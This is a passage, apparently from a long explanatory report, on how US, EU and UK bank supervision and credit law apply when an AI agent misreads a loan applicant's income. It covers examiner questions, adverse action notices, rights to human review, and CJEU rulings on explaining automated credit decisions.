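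The bank doesn't refuse anyone until the loan officer signs, but he may sign without reviewing the file. An examiner can test for this by counting his corrections. Suppose again that the agent misreads the income in 2% of files. An officer who has signed 1,000 files should have come across about 20 wrong figures. If the system shows that he corrected 15, the review works fairly well. If he corrected none, he is probably approving memos without opening the statements, and the bank shouldn't count his signature as a control.

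Someone on the loop would watch summary figures, such as the average income the agent records each week, but these are poor at revealing rare errors. The freelancer's missing $1,800 lowers the average across 1,000 applicants by $1.80. Even if 2% of the files had an error of that size, the average would fall by only $36, and it could easily change that much from week to week because the applicants differ. The OCC seems aware of the problem, because Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. For this agent, that would mean a person regularly adding up the deposits again in a sample of files.

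#### What the OCC offers on explanations

None of the sixteen components is mainly about explanation. Explanation is one factor in classifying risk, and it comes up again under compliance. There, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC acknowledges that AI's complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice that it is breaking a rule. The bank's legal obligations stay the same, so a lender legally required to give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal must still give them when it uses an agent. However, the framework includes no method for examiners to judge whether those reasons are true.

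The component on documentation and auditability might help more, since a good log can expose the misread income without any explanation from the agent.

### What an examiner could ask about the loan agent

The OCC's six pillars are abstract, so the table below applies them to the $15,000 loan. The questions are illustrations and don't come from the OCC's text.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the loan agent | Who could answer |
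|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | May it decide which deposits count as income, or only copy figures? | The manager responsible for the agent |
| Risk | What happens if its output is wrong | Did you classify it as a drafting tool or as part of the credit decision? | The risk staff who classified it |
| Control | What prevents a bad result | Do you open the statements before you sign, and how often do you change the income? | The loan officer, checked against the system's records |
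| Oversight | Who watches it and who is accountable | Who would notice if it started to undercount freelancers' income? | The monitoring staff and the executive in charge |
| Resilience | How the bank finds and repairs failures | If it misread one statement format for three weeks, could you find and reopen those refusals? | The heads of lending and operations |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls work | Can you show me the page the $2,400 came from, and your tests on irregular income? | Internal auditors, testers and perhaps the vendor |

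Examiners should be able to get the answer to each of these questions from a person or a record at the bank or its vendor. This offers some reassurance that they can still do their job, because they don't have to get the truth from the agent and can compare what different people say about it. If the risk staff classified the agent as a drafting tool because "the loan officer checks everything", and the loan officer says he trusts it because "risk approved it", the examiner has found a serious problem without looking at any code.

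Most of these questions would show that the bank's process is weak, but only the last would lead the examiner to the misread page in the freelancer's file, and only the one about reopening refusals would get her application looked at again. If the bank says it can't identify the affected applicants, the examiner learns that a known fault would go uncorrected for everyone it had already harmed.

An examiner could also ask about effective challenge, even though the document that made the term standard no longer applies. The framework has a component on internal audit and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster reports that some principles of model risk management may be useful for these systems, with adjustments for models that change continuously, come from a vendor or give varying answers. The adjustment for varying answers matters because a single run of the agent on a file doesn't show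 how it usually behaves.

Independent testing will be harder to arrange than the framework implies. At a big bank, a separate team can test the agent on a few hundred difficult statements. A small bank that rents the agent may have one person who picked the vendor, set up the product and now checks it, leaving the vendor's own tests as the only thorough ones. The OCC tells examiners to take a bank's size into account. That is fair to the bank, but the loan matters just as much to the freelancer when a small bank misreads her income.

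### State examiners, and what regulators are asking now

On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), whose members supervise 79% of US banks, released an AI Supervisory Framework. The OCC published its framework seven weeks later and described it as the first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' use of AI. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the CSBS framework gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers for sorting AI uses. The framework also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance on models leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

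The 79% is a share of banks, not of customers or money, and the OCC supervises several of the largest banks because they have national charters. The state framework also covers state-licensed financial companies that aren't banks, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. If the freelancer had applied to an online lender of that kind, the OCC's framework wouldn't apply, and a state examiner might be the official most likely to ask about the agent.

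Examiners didn't wait for either framework before asking banks about AI. Reuters reported earlier in 2026 that US regulators were raising it in routine examinations, and Schroeder recalls that they asked how banks use advanced models, what limits they set, and how they monitor them. These questions would suit the loan agent, but the worries behind them mostly concern cyberattacks and the stability of the financial system. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) draws on six sources to report that regulators were stepping up their efforts in October. A wrongly refused personal loan threatens neither security nor stability, so an examiner with six weeks at a bank could reasonably spend them all on the agent's access to payment systems without reviewing any refused applications.

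### Is flexible guidance enough?

The agencies' main argument for flexibility is that the technology changes too fast. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the agencies have signalled that the pace of change makes definitive guidance on generative and agentic AI impractical, but that banks must still confront the risks. A detailed rule about loan agents written in 2024 would probably describe products that banks no longer use. Another argument is that requirements should be proportionate to risk. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses. A bank that uses AI to summarise meetings shouldn't need the same paperwork as one that uses it to assess borrowers.

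The industry also says that the old guidance, SR 11-7, fitted language models badly. It suited statistical models that give the same output every time, and the *American Banker* article argues that applying it rigidly to language models slowed careful adoption. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) had told the White House's science office that existing federal rules could accommodate AI. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools.

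Even the supporters want some guidance, though. CBA asked that banks and their examiners share a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect. The *American Banker* article supports removing a framework that doesn't fit but warns against not replacing it. The OCC's November framework partly addresses this by telling banks what topics will come up, but two examiners could still look at the same loan officer's unread memos and disagree about whether the bank has a problem.

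The framework also seems to give examiners little guidance on what to do when a bank can't explain a refusal, and to require little of the bank's board. The OCC acknowledges that AI can make outcomes hard to explain but leaves the bank to consider the matter. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior managers "may" set a risk appetite for AI (how much risk the bank will accept) and "may" name accountable executives, so a board that did neither wouldn't violate any of the framework's expectations.

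The OCC could reply that other law fills both gaps, since lenders already have to give reasons for refusals and directors already have a duty to oversee the bank. This is more convincing for boards than for refusals, because an examiner can question directors about an agent under the directors' general duties, but a duty to give reasons does little good if nobody can check whether the reasons are true.

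According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

A reasonable compromise would be for the OCC to let banks decide how to test an agent and whether a person should approve each memo, but require them to keep records of what the agent read, what it wrote down and which version of the software was running. That requirement would still apply when the models change, and it would make the answers to every question in the table easier to check. The records would take up storage and raise privacy concerns, since bank statements are sensitive, but lenders already keep application files.

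### How supervisors abroad approach it

The Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports bank supervisors around the world, found in *Managing explanations* (2025) that few national authorities had detailed guidance on model risk. Such guidance often didn't mention explainability by name, but it was implicit in what supervisors asked of banks on documentation, validation and review, because a bank can hardly validate a model that nobody understands. Banks would struggle to meet those demands with complex AI models, especially models supplied by a vendor.

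Its paper proposes allowing a bank to use a model that is hard to explain if the model performs better and the bank adds safeguards, with tighter limits where models determine how much capital a bank must hold. This makes sense for a bank's overall losses. It helps a refused applicant much less, because a model that makes fewer mistakes on average may still have made one about her, and its better performance doesn't give her a reason for the refusal that she could dispute.

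Britain is firmer than the United States about who is responsible. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks for safety, has applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It expects the board to decide how much model risk the bank will accept, approve the policy and appoint an accountable individual, whereas the OCC only suggests steps like these. The PRA's definition of a model also allows for outputs that aren't numbers, so an agent that writes credit memos could arguably fall within it. The principles are expectations, not statute, but the PRA has made no promise like the one in SR 26-2 to banks that disregard them.

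*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. They have a point when an officer signs forty memos a day without reading the statements. But an accountable executive can't notice one misread income, so a bank that drops the officer's review needs another way to find the error.

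Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover AI across the financial sector, including agents. Firms would judge each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Impact and reliance resemble the OCC's factors of consequences and transfer of agency. The OCC gives complexity less weight because a simple system can do great damage, but complexity also affects how easily anyone can find out why a decision went wrong. Refusing a $15,000 loan has small consequences for a bank, so under the OCC's approach the agent behind the refusal could get light controls even if nobody at the bank can explain how it works out an applicant's income.

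## What must a lender tell a refused applicant in the United States?

The bank has to answer the freelancer's application even if no examiner ever opens her file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her how to get them. Congress passed the act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and two years later extended it to race, religion, age and several other grounds. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives the applicant further rights.

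These duties apply no matter who or what makes the decision. According to the official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), ECOA covers all methods of evaluating credit, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system".

### Who gets a notice, and when

Lawyers call the bank's letter an adverse action notice. Besides refusals, adverse action includes closing someone's credit line or worsening its terms, unless the lender does the same to substantially all accounts in the same class. ECOA applies only to credit, so if the bank closed the freelancer's checking account, she would have no right under this act to know why.

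The deadlines below come from the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on notices.

| What happened | What the lender must do |
|---|---|
| She sent a complete application | Tell her the decision within 30 days |
| The lender refused an incomplete application | Notify her within 30 days of refusing, unless it asked for the missing information instead |
| The lender took adverse action on her existing credit account | Notify her within 30 days |
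| The lender offered different terms and she didn't accept | Notify her within 90 days of the offer |
| The applicant was a business with revenue above $1 million | Notify it within a reasonable time, and give written reasons if it asks in writing within 60 days |

The lender can put the reasons in the letter or tell the freelancer that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days from her request to answer. Because lenders can wait for a request, many people probably never learn the reasons. If she had applied as a small business, the bank could have told her about her right to ask when she applied, before refusing her. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all of these notices orally.

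If an application is missing a page, the bank can write to the applicant, say what it needs and set a reasonable deadline. If she misses the deadline, the bank owes her no further notice. If she sends the page late, the bank may make her start again, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Banks already use AI agents to chase missing documents, so an agent that wrongly recorded a page as missing could end her application without anyone giving a reason for refusing it. However, the bank can't refuse her for incompleteness when it already had enough information to decide.

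There is a similar gap when somebody applies to several lenders on her behalf, as a loan broker might. If she accepts one lender's offer, the others don't have to tell her anything. This may become more common, because PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults would let an AI agent compare credit offers for them. (Comparing offers isn't the same as applying, but the step from one to the other is short.)

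### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, meaning the main factors behind the decision. It also rules out two popular excuses: that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards, and that her score was too low. This notice for the $15,000 loan uses both:

> Thank you for applying for a $15,000 personal loan. We cannot approve your request because your application did not reach the minimum score under our lending policy. We hope to serve you in the future.

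It breaks the rule, and would still break it if the bank added the score of 0.73 and the cutoff of 0.80.

The bank might instead copy the reason from the agent's memo and write "two late card payments in the past year". That reason is specific and true, but a letter that gave only that reason would be unlawful. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The misread income lowered the freelancer's score more than the late payments did, so the letter would have to include income.

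A notice that probably complies would look like this:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan of $15,000.
>
> Our principal reasons are:
> 1. Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
> 2. Late payments on existing credit
>
> [The bank's name and address, the standard paragraph on discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that enforces the law for this bank]

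Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons a bank can list, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders generally treat four as the limit. The commentary also lets the lender choose among several methods of picking the reasons, and these can produce different lists from the same model.

The compliant notice doesn't include the figure $2,400, and the law doesn't require it to. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant moved too recently. For the same reason, the bank could shorten the first item to "income". The freelancer knows she earns about $4,200 a month, so she would naturally conclude that the bank considers that too little. She might ask for a smaller loan or look for more work, when she should send the bank her statements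 again.

Short notices have some merit, since most people will read four phrases but not four pages, and an account of how each factor affected the score could be hard to write accurately. But a notice could still include the value the bank used, which would add only one line. US law requires a faithful explanation, in that the notice must name what actually counted against the applicant, but it doesn't require enough detail to check whether the bank had its facts right.

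Under Regulation B, a defective notice isn't a violation if it results from an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error despite reasonable precautions, and the lender corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. A bank that sent the late-payments letter might try this defence. It would have a decent case if it regularly compared its agent's stated reasons with the scoring model's factors and missed this mismatch, but a poor one if it had never compared them.

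### Does an AI agent score or judge?

The rules on reasons differ a little depending on whether the lender uses a credit scoring system or a judgmental system. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a credit scoring system is one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and the loan. To gain the full legal status of a validated system, it has to pass four tests, which the Federal Reserve (2010) has summarised. The system must:

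- rest on data that compare creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants
- serve a legitimate business purpose, such as reducing bad debts
- use accepted statistical methods
- go through the same checks again periodically

Any system that fails one of these is a judgmental system, even if no person does any judging.

The freelancer's scoring model presumably passes. Her agent only read the statements and reported a number, so it arguably didn't evaluate her creditworthiness any more than a clerk with a calculator would have.

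Suppose the bank drops the scoring model and lets the agent read the whole file and recommend a decision. Although the agent is software, it can give weight to anything in the file and may not treat the same file the same way twice. It would also have trouble meeting the first test, because a general-purpose language model learned from text and not from a comparison of borrowers who repaid with borrowers who didn't. A bank could try to fix this by running the agent on 50,000 old applications, checking its recommendations against what happened to the loans, and repeating the exercise whenever the vendor changed the model. Until a bank does something like that, its agent is most likely a judgmental system, though this is only a reading of definitions drafted with people and scorecards in mind.

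In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". That person is hard to identify when an agent writes the memo. If it is the loan officer, and he read only the memo, then "two late card payments" describes what he reviewed quite well. A bank could then turn an agent's justification into a lawful reason by having an employee read and sign it. If the agent made the decision, no person reviewed the factors behind it. The nearest equivalent to those factors is whatever the agent relied on, which the bank may not know.

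The first reading seems wrong to me under the commentary's own terms, because the requirement to describe accurately the factors actually considered applies to every kind of system. A recommendation that the officer merely signed was part of how the bank considered her application, and so were the factors behind it. But a bank's lawyer could argue otherwise.

The commentary is clearer about lenders that combine the two systems. The lender must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. Our freelancer failed the scoring stage, so her notice has to name the factors in the model, whatever the officer later thought of the memo. If her score had fallen between the ranges for approval and refusal, and the officer had refused her after reading the file, the reasons would have to come from both stages.

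The classification also affects how the agent may use age. A validated scoring system may use age as a factor, as long as it doesn't count against applicants who are 62 or older. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess some element of creditworthiness, such as how long a person's income is likely to continue. An agent that reads bank statements can easily infer an applicant's age from pension payments, so a bank that treats its agent as a judgmental system has to make sure the agent doesn't mark people down simply for being older.

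In either case, the bank must keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information it used to evaluate her, for 25 months after notifying her. The $2,400 figure surely belongs in that file, but it is less clear whether the agent's log does.

### What the credit report adds

The FCRA applies if the bank refused the freelancer at least partly because of a consumer report, usually a credit report from one of the big bureaus. The bank must give her the name and contact details of the company that supplied the report, and tell her that this company didn't make the decision. She can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days. If the bank used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally up to four, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

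The Federal Reserve drafted model notices that cover both acts (*Equal Credit Opportunity*, 2011), so she would probably get everything in one letter. It might contain two similar lists, one of the factors that lowered her credit score and one of the bank's reasons for refusing her. Her score could be low because of late payments and a high card balance, while the bank refused her mainly over income. Under the CFPB's commentary, listing the factors behind a credit score doesn't count as giving the reasons for a refusal, and neither does saying that the bank used a credit report.

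She can also dispute errors in the report. The bureau must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. This is the closest the federal law on refusals comes to contesting, because the bureau must consider her challenge and can change the record.

The FCRA lets her dispute the late payments in her credit report, but those are real. It gives her no way to challenge the wrong income figure that led the bank to refuse her, because that figure isn't in the report. The bank's own agent produced it from statements she sent in herself.

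She would have had stronger rights if the bank had bought the $2,400 figure. PYMNTS makes this point about rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender got the record. Some companies now compile income and spending summaries from people's bank accounts and accept that they are consumer reporting agencies. If one of them had supplied the figure, the bank would have had to name that company, and she could have seen its file on her and disputed the number. She loses this protection by providing the documents herself. That seems odd, but the FCRA regulates the trade in information about people, and a bank that reads a customer's own statements isn't part of that trade.

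### The CFPB's two circulars

As lenders adopted more complex models, some found it hard to say which factors had caused a refusal. The CFPB responded with two circulars, policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer law.

The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even when its algorithm prevents it from identifying them accurately. A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't explain the model's refusals well enough to write the notice.

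Regulation B comes with sample notices, one of which has a checklist of common reasons for refusal, and lenders tended to tick the closest one. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told them that if the real reason isn't on the list, they must write it in, even if it would surprise the applicant. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that her profession predicted a low income. Likewise, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops probably can't just write "purchasing history". It would need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

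The phrase about insufficient income was acceptable in the freelancer's notice because her income was a factor in the model. In the CFPB's two examples, the general phrase hides the factor that the model used.

Industry groups objected to the CFPB's use of circulars more than to the idea of giving reasons. They argued that the agency was making new rules without the public notice and comment that the law requires. Under new leadership, the CFPB adopted a similar view, and on May 12, 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including Circular 2022-03. It does not seem to have withdrawn Circular 2023-03. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library, but its entry for the Federal Register version of *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) has no such note.

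The objection has some force against the shopping example. If a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short, it is fair to ask why it can't write "purchasing history" without naming the shops. The CFPB could reply that length of residence is a single factor, while purchasing history could cover hundreds. This is a good reply, but it goes beyond the text of the commentary. The objection is much weaker against the main point of the 2022 circular, because Regulation B has no exception for lenders that don't understand their own models.

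The withdrawal therefore changed less than it might appear to. Circulars never imposed duties of their own, as the CFPB says in the 2023 one. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, which only Congress can repeal. Besides the CFPB, the OCC and the other banking agencies enforce it at the banks they supervise, and state attorneys general can bring cases. A refused applicant can also sue for her losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her lawyer's fees. The main change is that applicants no longer have an agency that warns lenders how it will treat them and is keen to act on that warning.

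### What the 2026 rule on discrimination changed

In April 2026 the CFPB made a much bigger change through a formal rule. Under *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21, ECOA no longer covers lending practices that are neutral on their face but harm one group more than another (disparate impact). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts the special credit programs that for-profit lenders may offer to disadvantaged groups. It does not change the section on notices, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms, or the duty to keep records.

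Suppose a scoring model counts gaps in rental history against applicants, and so refuses 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. Under the old Regulation B, the lender might have had to show that using rental history met a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Whoever challenges the model now has to show intent. A neutral factor is still illegal if it works as a proxy for race and somebody designed or applied it for that purpose. A model has no purposes in the relevant sense, so the intent has to be that of the people who built it or kept using it. A developer who let the software find whatever predicted default may have had no such intent.

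The CFPB argues that ECOA's text doesn't mention effects and that the old rule relied on committee reports from the 1970s. NCLC replies that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, much like the employment law under which the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact, and that regulators of both parties read ECOA to cover disparate impact for almost 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they could reject the CFPB's new interpretation as easily as the old one. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, but it didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

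The change makes notices more important but less useful. In 2023, the CFPB described them as a tool for detecting discrimination. But a refused applicant who reads "length of rental history" doesn't learn how that factor affects other people or what anyone intended.

The freelancer is better placed than most borrowers because she wants the $15,000 to fix her roof. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to improve or maintain a home, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows claims of disparate impact. If she had wanted the money for a car, she would have had to rely on state law.

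State law can be an alternative to federal law. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general maintain that federal agencies can't rewrite civil rights statutes, and that their own states' laws still forbid unjustified disparate impact, including in loans. Massachusetts had already applied its ban to an algorithm in July 2025, when the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. She alleged that Earnest's model had used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that another rule had automatically refused some people because of their immigration status. She also alleged that Earnest had given refused applicants inaccurate reasons. The settlement required Earnest to test its models regularly and report to the state.

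No court ruled on these claims, so the case doesn't establish that using college default rates is illegal, but it shows how an official can use the laws on notices and discrimination together. An investigator who has both the model and the letters can compare them, which none of the recipients could do.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, returned to consumer protection on November 16 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026), his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. According to PYMNTS, he warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he also discussed banks that can't tell whether an AI agent has a customer's permission to act in her account, and trading algorithms that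 might destabilise markets. A governor's speech creates no duties for lenders, and rental records are the kind of factor that is now hard to challenge under Regulation B unless somebody chose them in order to discriminate.

### Can she make a person look again?

If the freelancer guesses what went wrong and phones the bank, an employee may well agree to look at her statements again, as many lenders do when customers ask, but neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires this. ECOA entitles her to reasons and lets her sue if the bank broke the law. Under the FCRA, she can have the bureau investigate, but even if it decides in her favor, the bank doesn't have to reopen her application. She has to apply again and hope the agent reads the statements correctly this time. Of the four things Kaminski and Urban think she needs, she has notice of the decision and rather thin reasons, but no forum at the bank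 and no one there with a duty to change the result.

Some states have begun to add a right to human review, meaning that a person with authority to change the decision reconsiders it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, including those in lending. From January 1, 2027, someone who gets an adverse result from an automated system will be able to ask the business to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

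This is almost exactly what the freelancer needs. The weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable". Comparing one figure with three months of statements might take an employee ten minutes, which seems reasonable for a $15,000 loan, but a lender that refuses thousands of people a month for much smaller sums will argue otherwise. A national bank could also argue that federal banking law overrides state law. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that this depends on how much a state law interferes with a national bank's powers, and courts will have to apply that test to rules like Colorado's.

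California regulates automated decisions, including those on lending, through privacy law. Its privacy agency adopted rules in 2025, and businesses that were already using such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

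The rules also set a sensible test for human involvement. Someone at the business must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who skims a memo and signs it would fail this test, so the bank couldn't claim that a human had decided.

However, most refused borrowers won't benefit. California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and much of what falls under the FCRA. Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers information people give a bank to get a loan for personal or household purposes, including the bank statements the freelancer submitted for her roof loan. If she had applied for $15,000 to buy equipment for her business, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption might not apply, and she could have a stronger claim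 to an explanation and an appeal.

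## What can a refused applicant demand in the European Union and Britain?

If the freelancer lived in Vienna, a privacy law would help her with her bank. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any organisation that handles information about people, and it has no general exemption for banks like the one in California. The EU has since added a consumer credit directive that deals directly with loan refusals and an AI act, most of whose rules for lenders are still to come. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced the article on automated decisions in 2026.

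The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. For the roof loan, the bank is the controller, and it normally remains so even if it rents the agent from a vendor.

### Finding the wrong number

The GDPR rights most useful to the freelancer apply whether an AI agent or a loan officer misread her statements. Under Article 15 she can ask the bank for a copy of the data it holds about her, and under Article 16 she can have inaccurate data corrected. The bank normally has a month to respond and can't charge her for the first copy. These rights also cover data the bank generated itself, so she can ask what monthly income it recorded for her. Once she sees the wrong figure of $2,400, she can resend her statements and demand a correction.

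The bank could, however, correct the figure to $4,200 and leave the refusal as it was. To challenge the refusal itself under the GDPR, she needs Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 forbids these decisions unless one of three exceptions applies:

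- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

A bank will usually rely on the contract or on consent to justify an automated decision. It must then let the applicant give her side, contest the decision, and have a person at the bank intervene. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

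### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Article 22 lists the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, but doesn't mention explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves.

In a 2017 article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They cited the weak status of the recital and the wording of Article 15, which is the same as in the articles on what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. No decision exists yet at that stage, so they thought the words could only mean a general description of how the system works. On this view, the bank would only have to tell the freelancer that it scores applicants on income,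 debts and payment history.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of the result. If a model always gives the same score for the same facts, someone who knows how it works and what went into it can work out why it gave that score. This argument works well for the freelancer's scoring model, but less well for an AI agent that may read the same statement differently twice.

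Wachter and her colleagues gave the better account of how legislators drafted the text, but Selbst and Powles explained the right's purpose better. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, eventually relied mostly on that purpose. It first had to decide whose decision an applicant could ask about.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

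SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores consumers on how likely they are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

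Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank makes a decision, the agency doesn't have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank can't explain it because it doesn't know.

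The CJEU ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumers in almost all cases. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions, so an agency that produces these scores without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects.

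The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA qualified for an exception. A section of German law might have authorised the scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about it because it regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22. Regulators have since applied it to other agencies. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled that one of them, KSV1870, had scored consumers unlawfully (PPC Land, *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*). The case began when an energy supplier automatically rejected a customer because of her credit score.

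The freelancer's bank runs its own scoring model, so it can't claim that somebody else knows how the score was calculated. It might still argue that its loan officer made the decision. The freelancer could reply that the CJEU defined "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and that the bank almost always follows the score. The bank's records would show who is right. If its officers had approved 2 of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below 0.80, the score determined the outcome, but if they had approved 300, it probably didn't. The CJEU gave no percentage, so the cases in between will be open to dispute.

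The agent's income figure changed the result, but it fits the judgment less well because it is a measurement, not a prediction of whether she will repay.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what she must be able to understand

The leading European judgment on explanations of automated decisions, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company turned down CK, a Viennese woman, because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had judged through an automated assessment that she couldn't afford it. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her.

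In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by telling CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it thought the agency had done enough. CK challenged the refusal in court.

The Vienna court that heard CK's case appointed an expert, who listed what she would need: her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the agency should also hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable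 to pay €10 a month.

The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires, and whether trade secrets limit it. The CJEU held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result. Even if the system is complex, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", because otherwise she can't effectively give her side or contest the decision.

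To meet this duty, the agency has to make it possible for her to understand which of her data the system used. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Lawyers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

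That would work very well for the freelancer. Her score was 0.73 with an income of $2,400 and would have been 0.82 with $4,200. If the score rises evenly between these figures, the bank could write:

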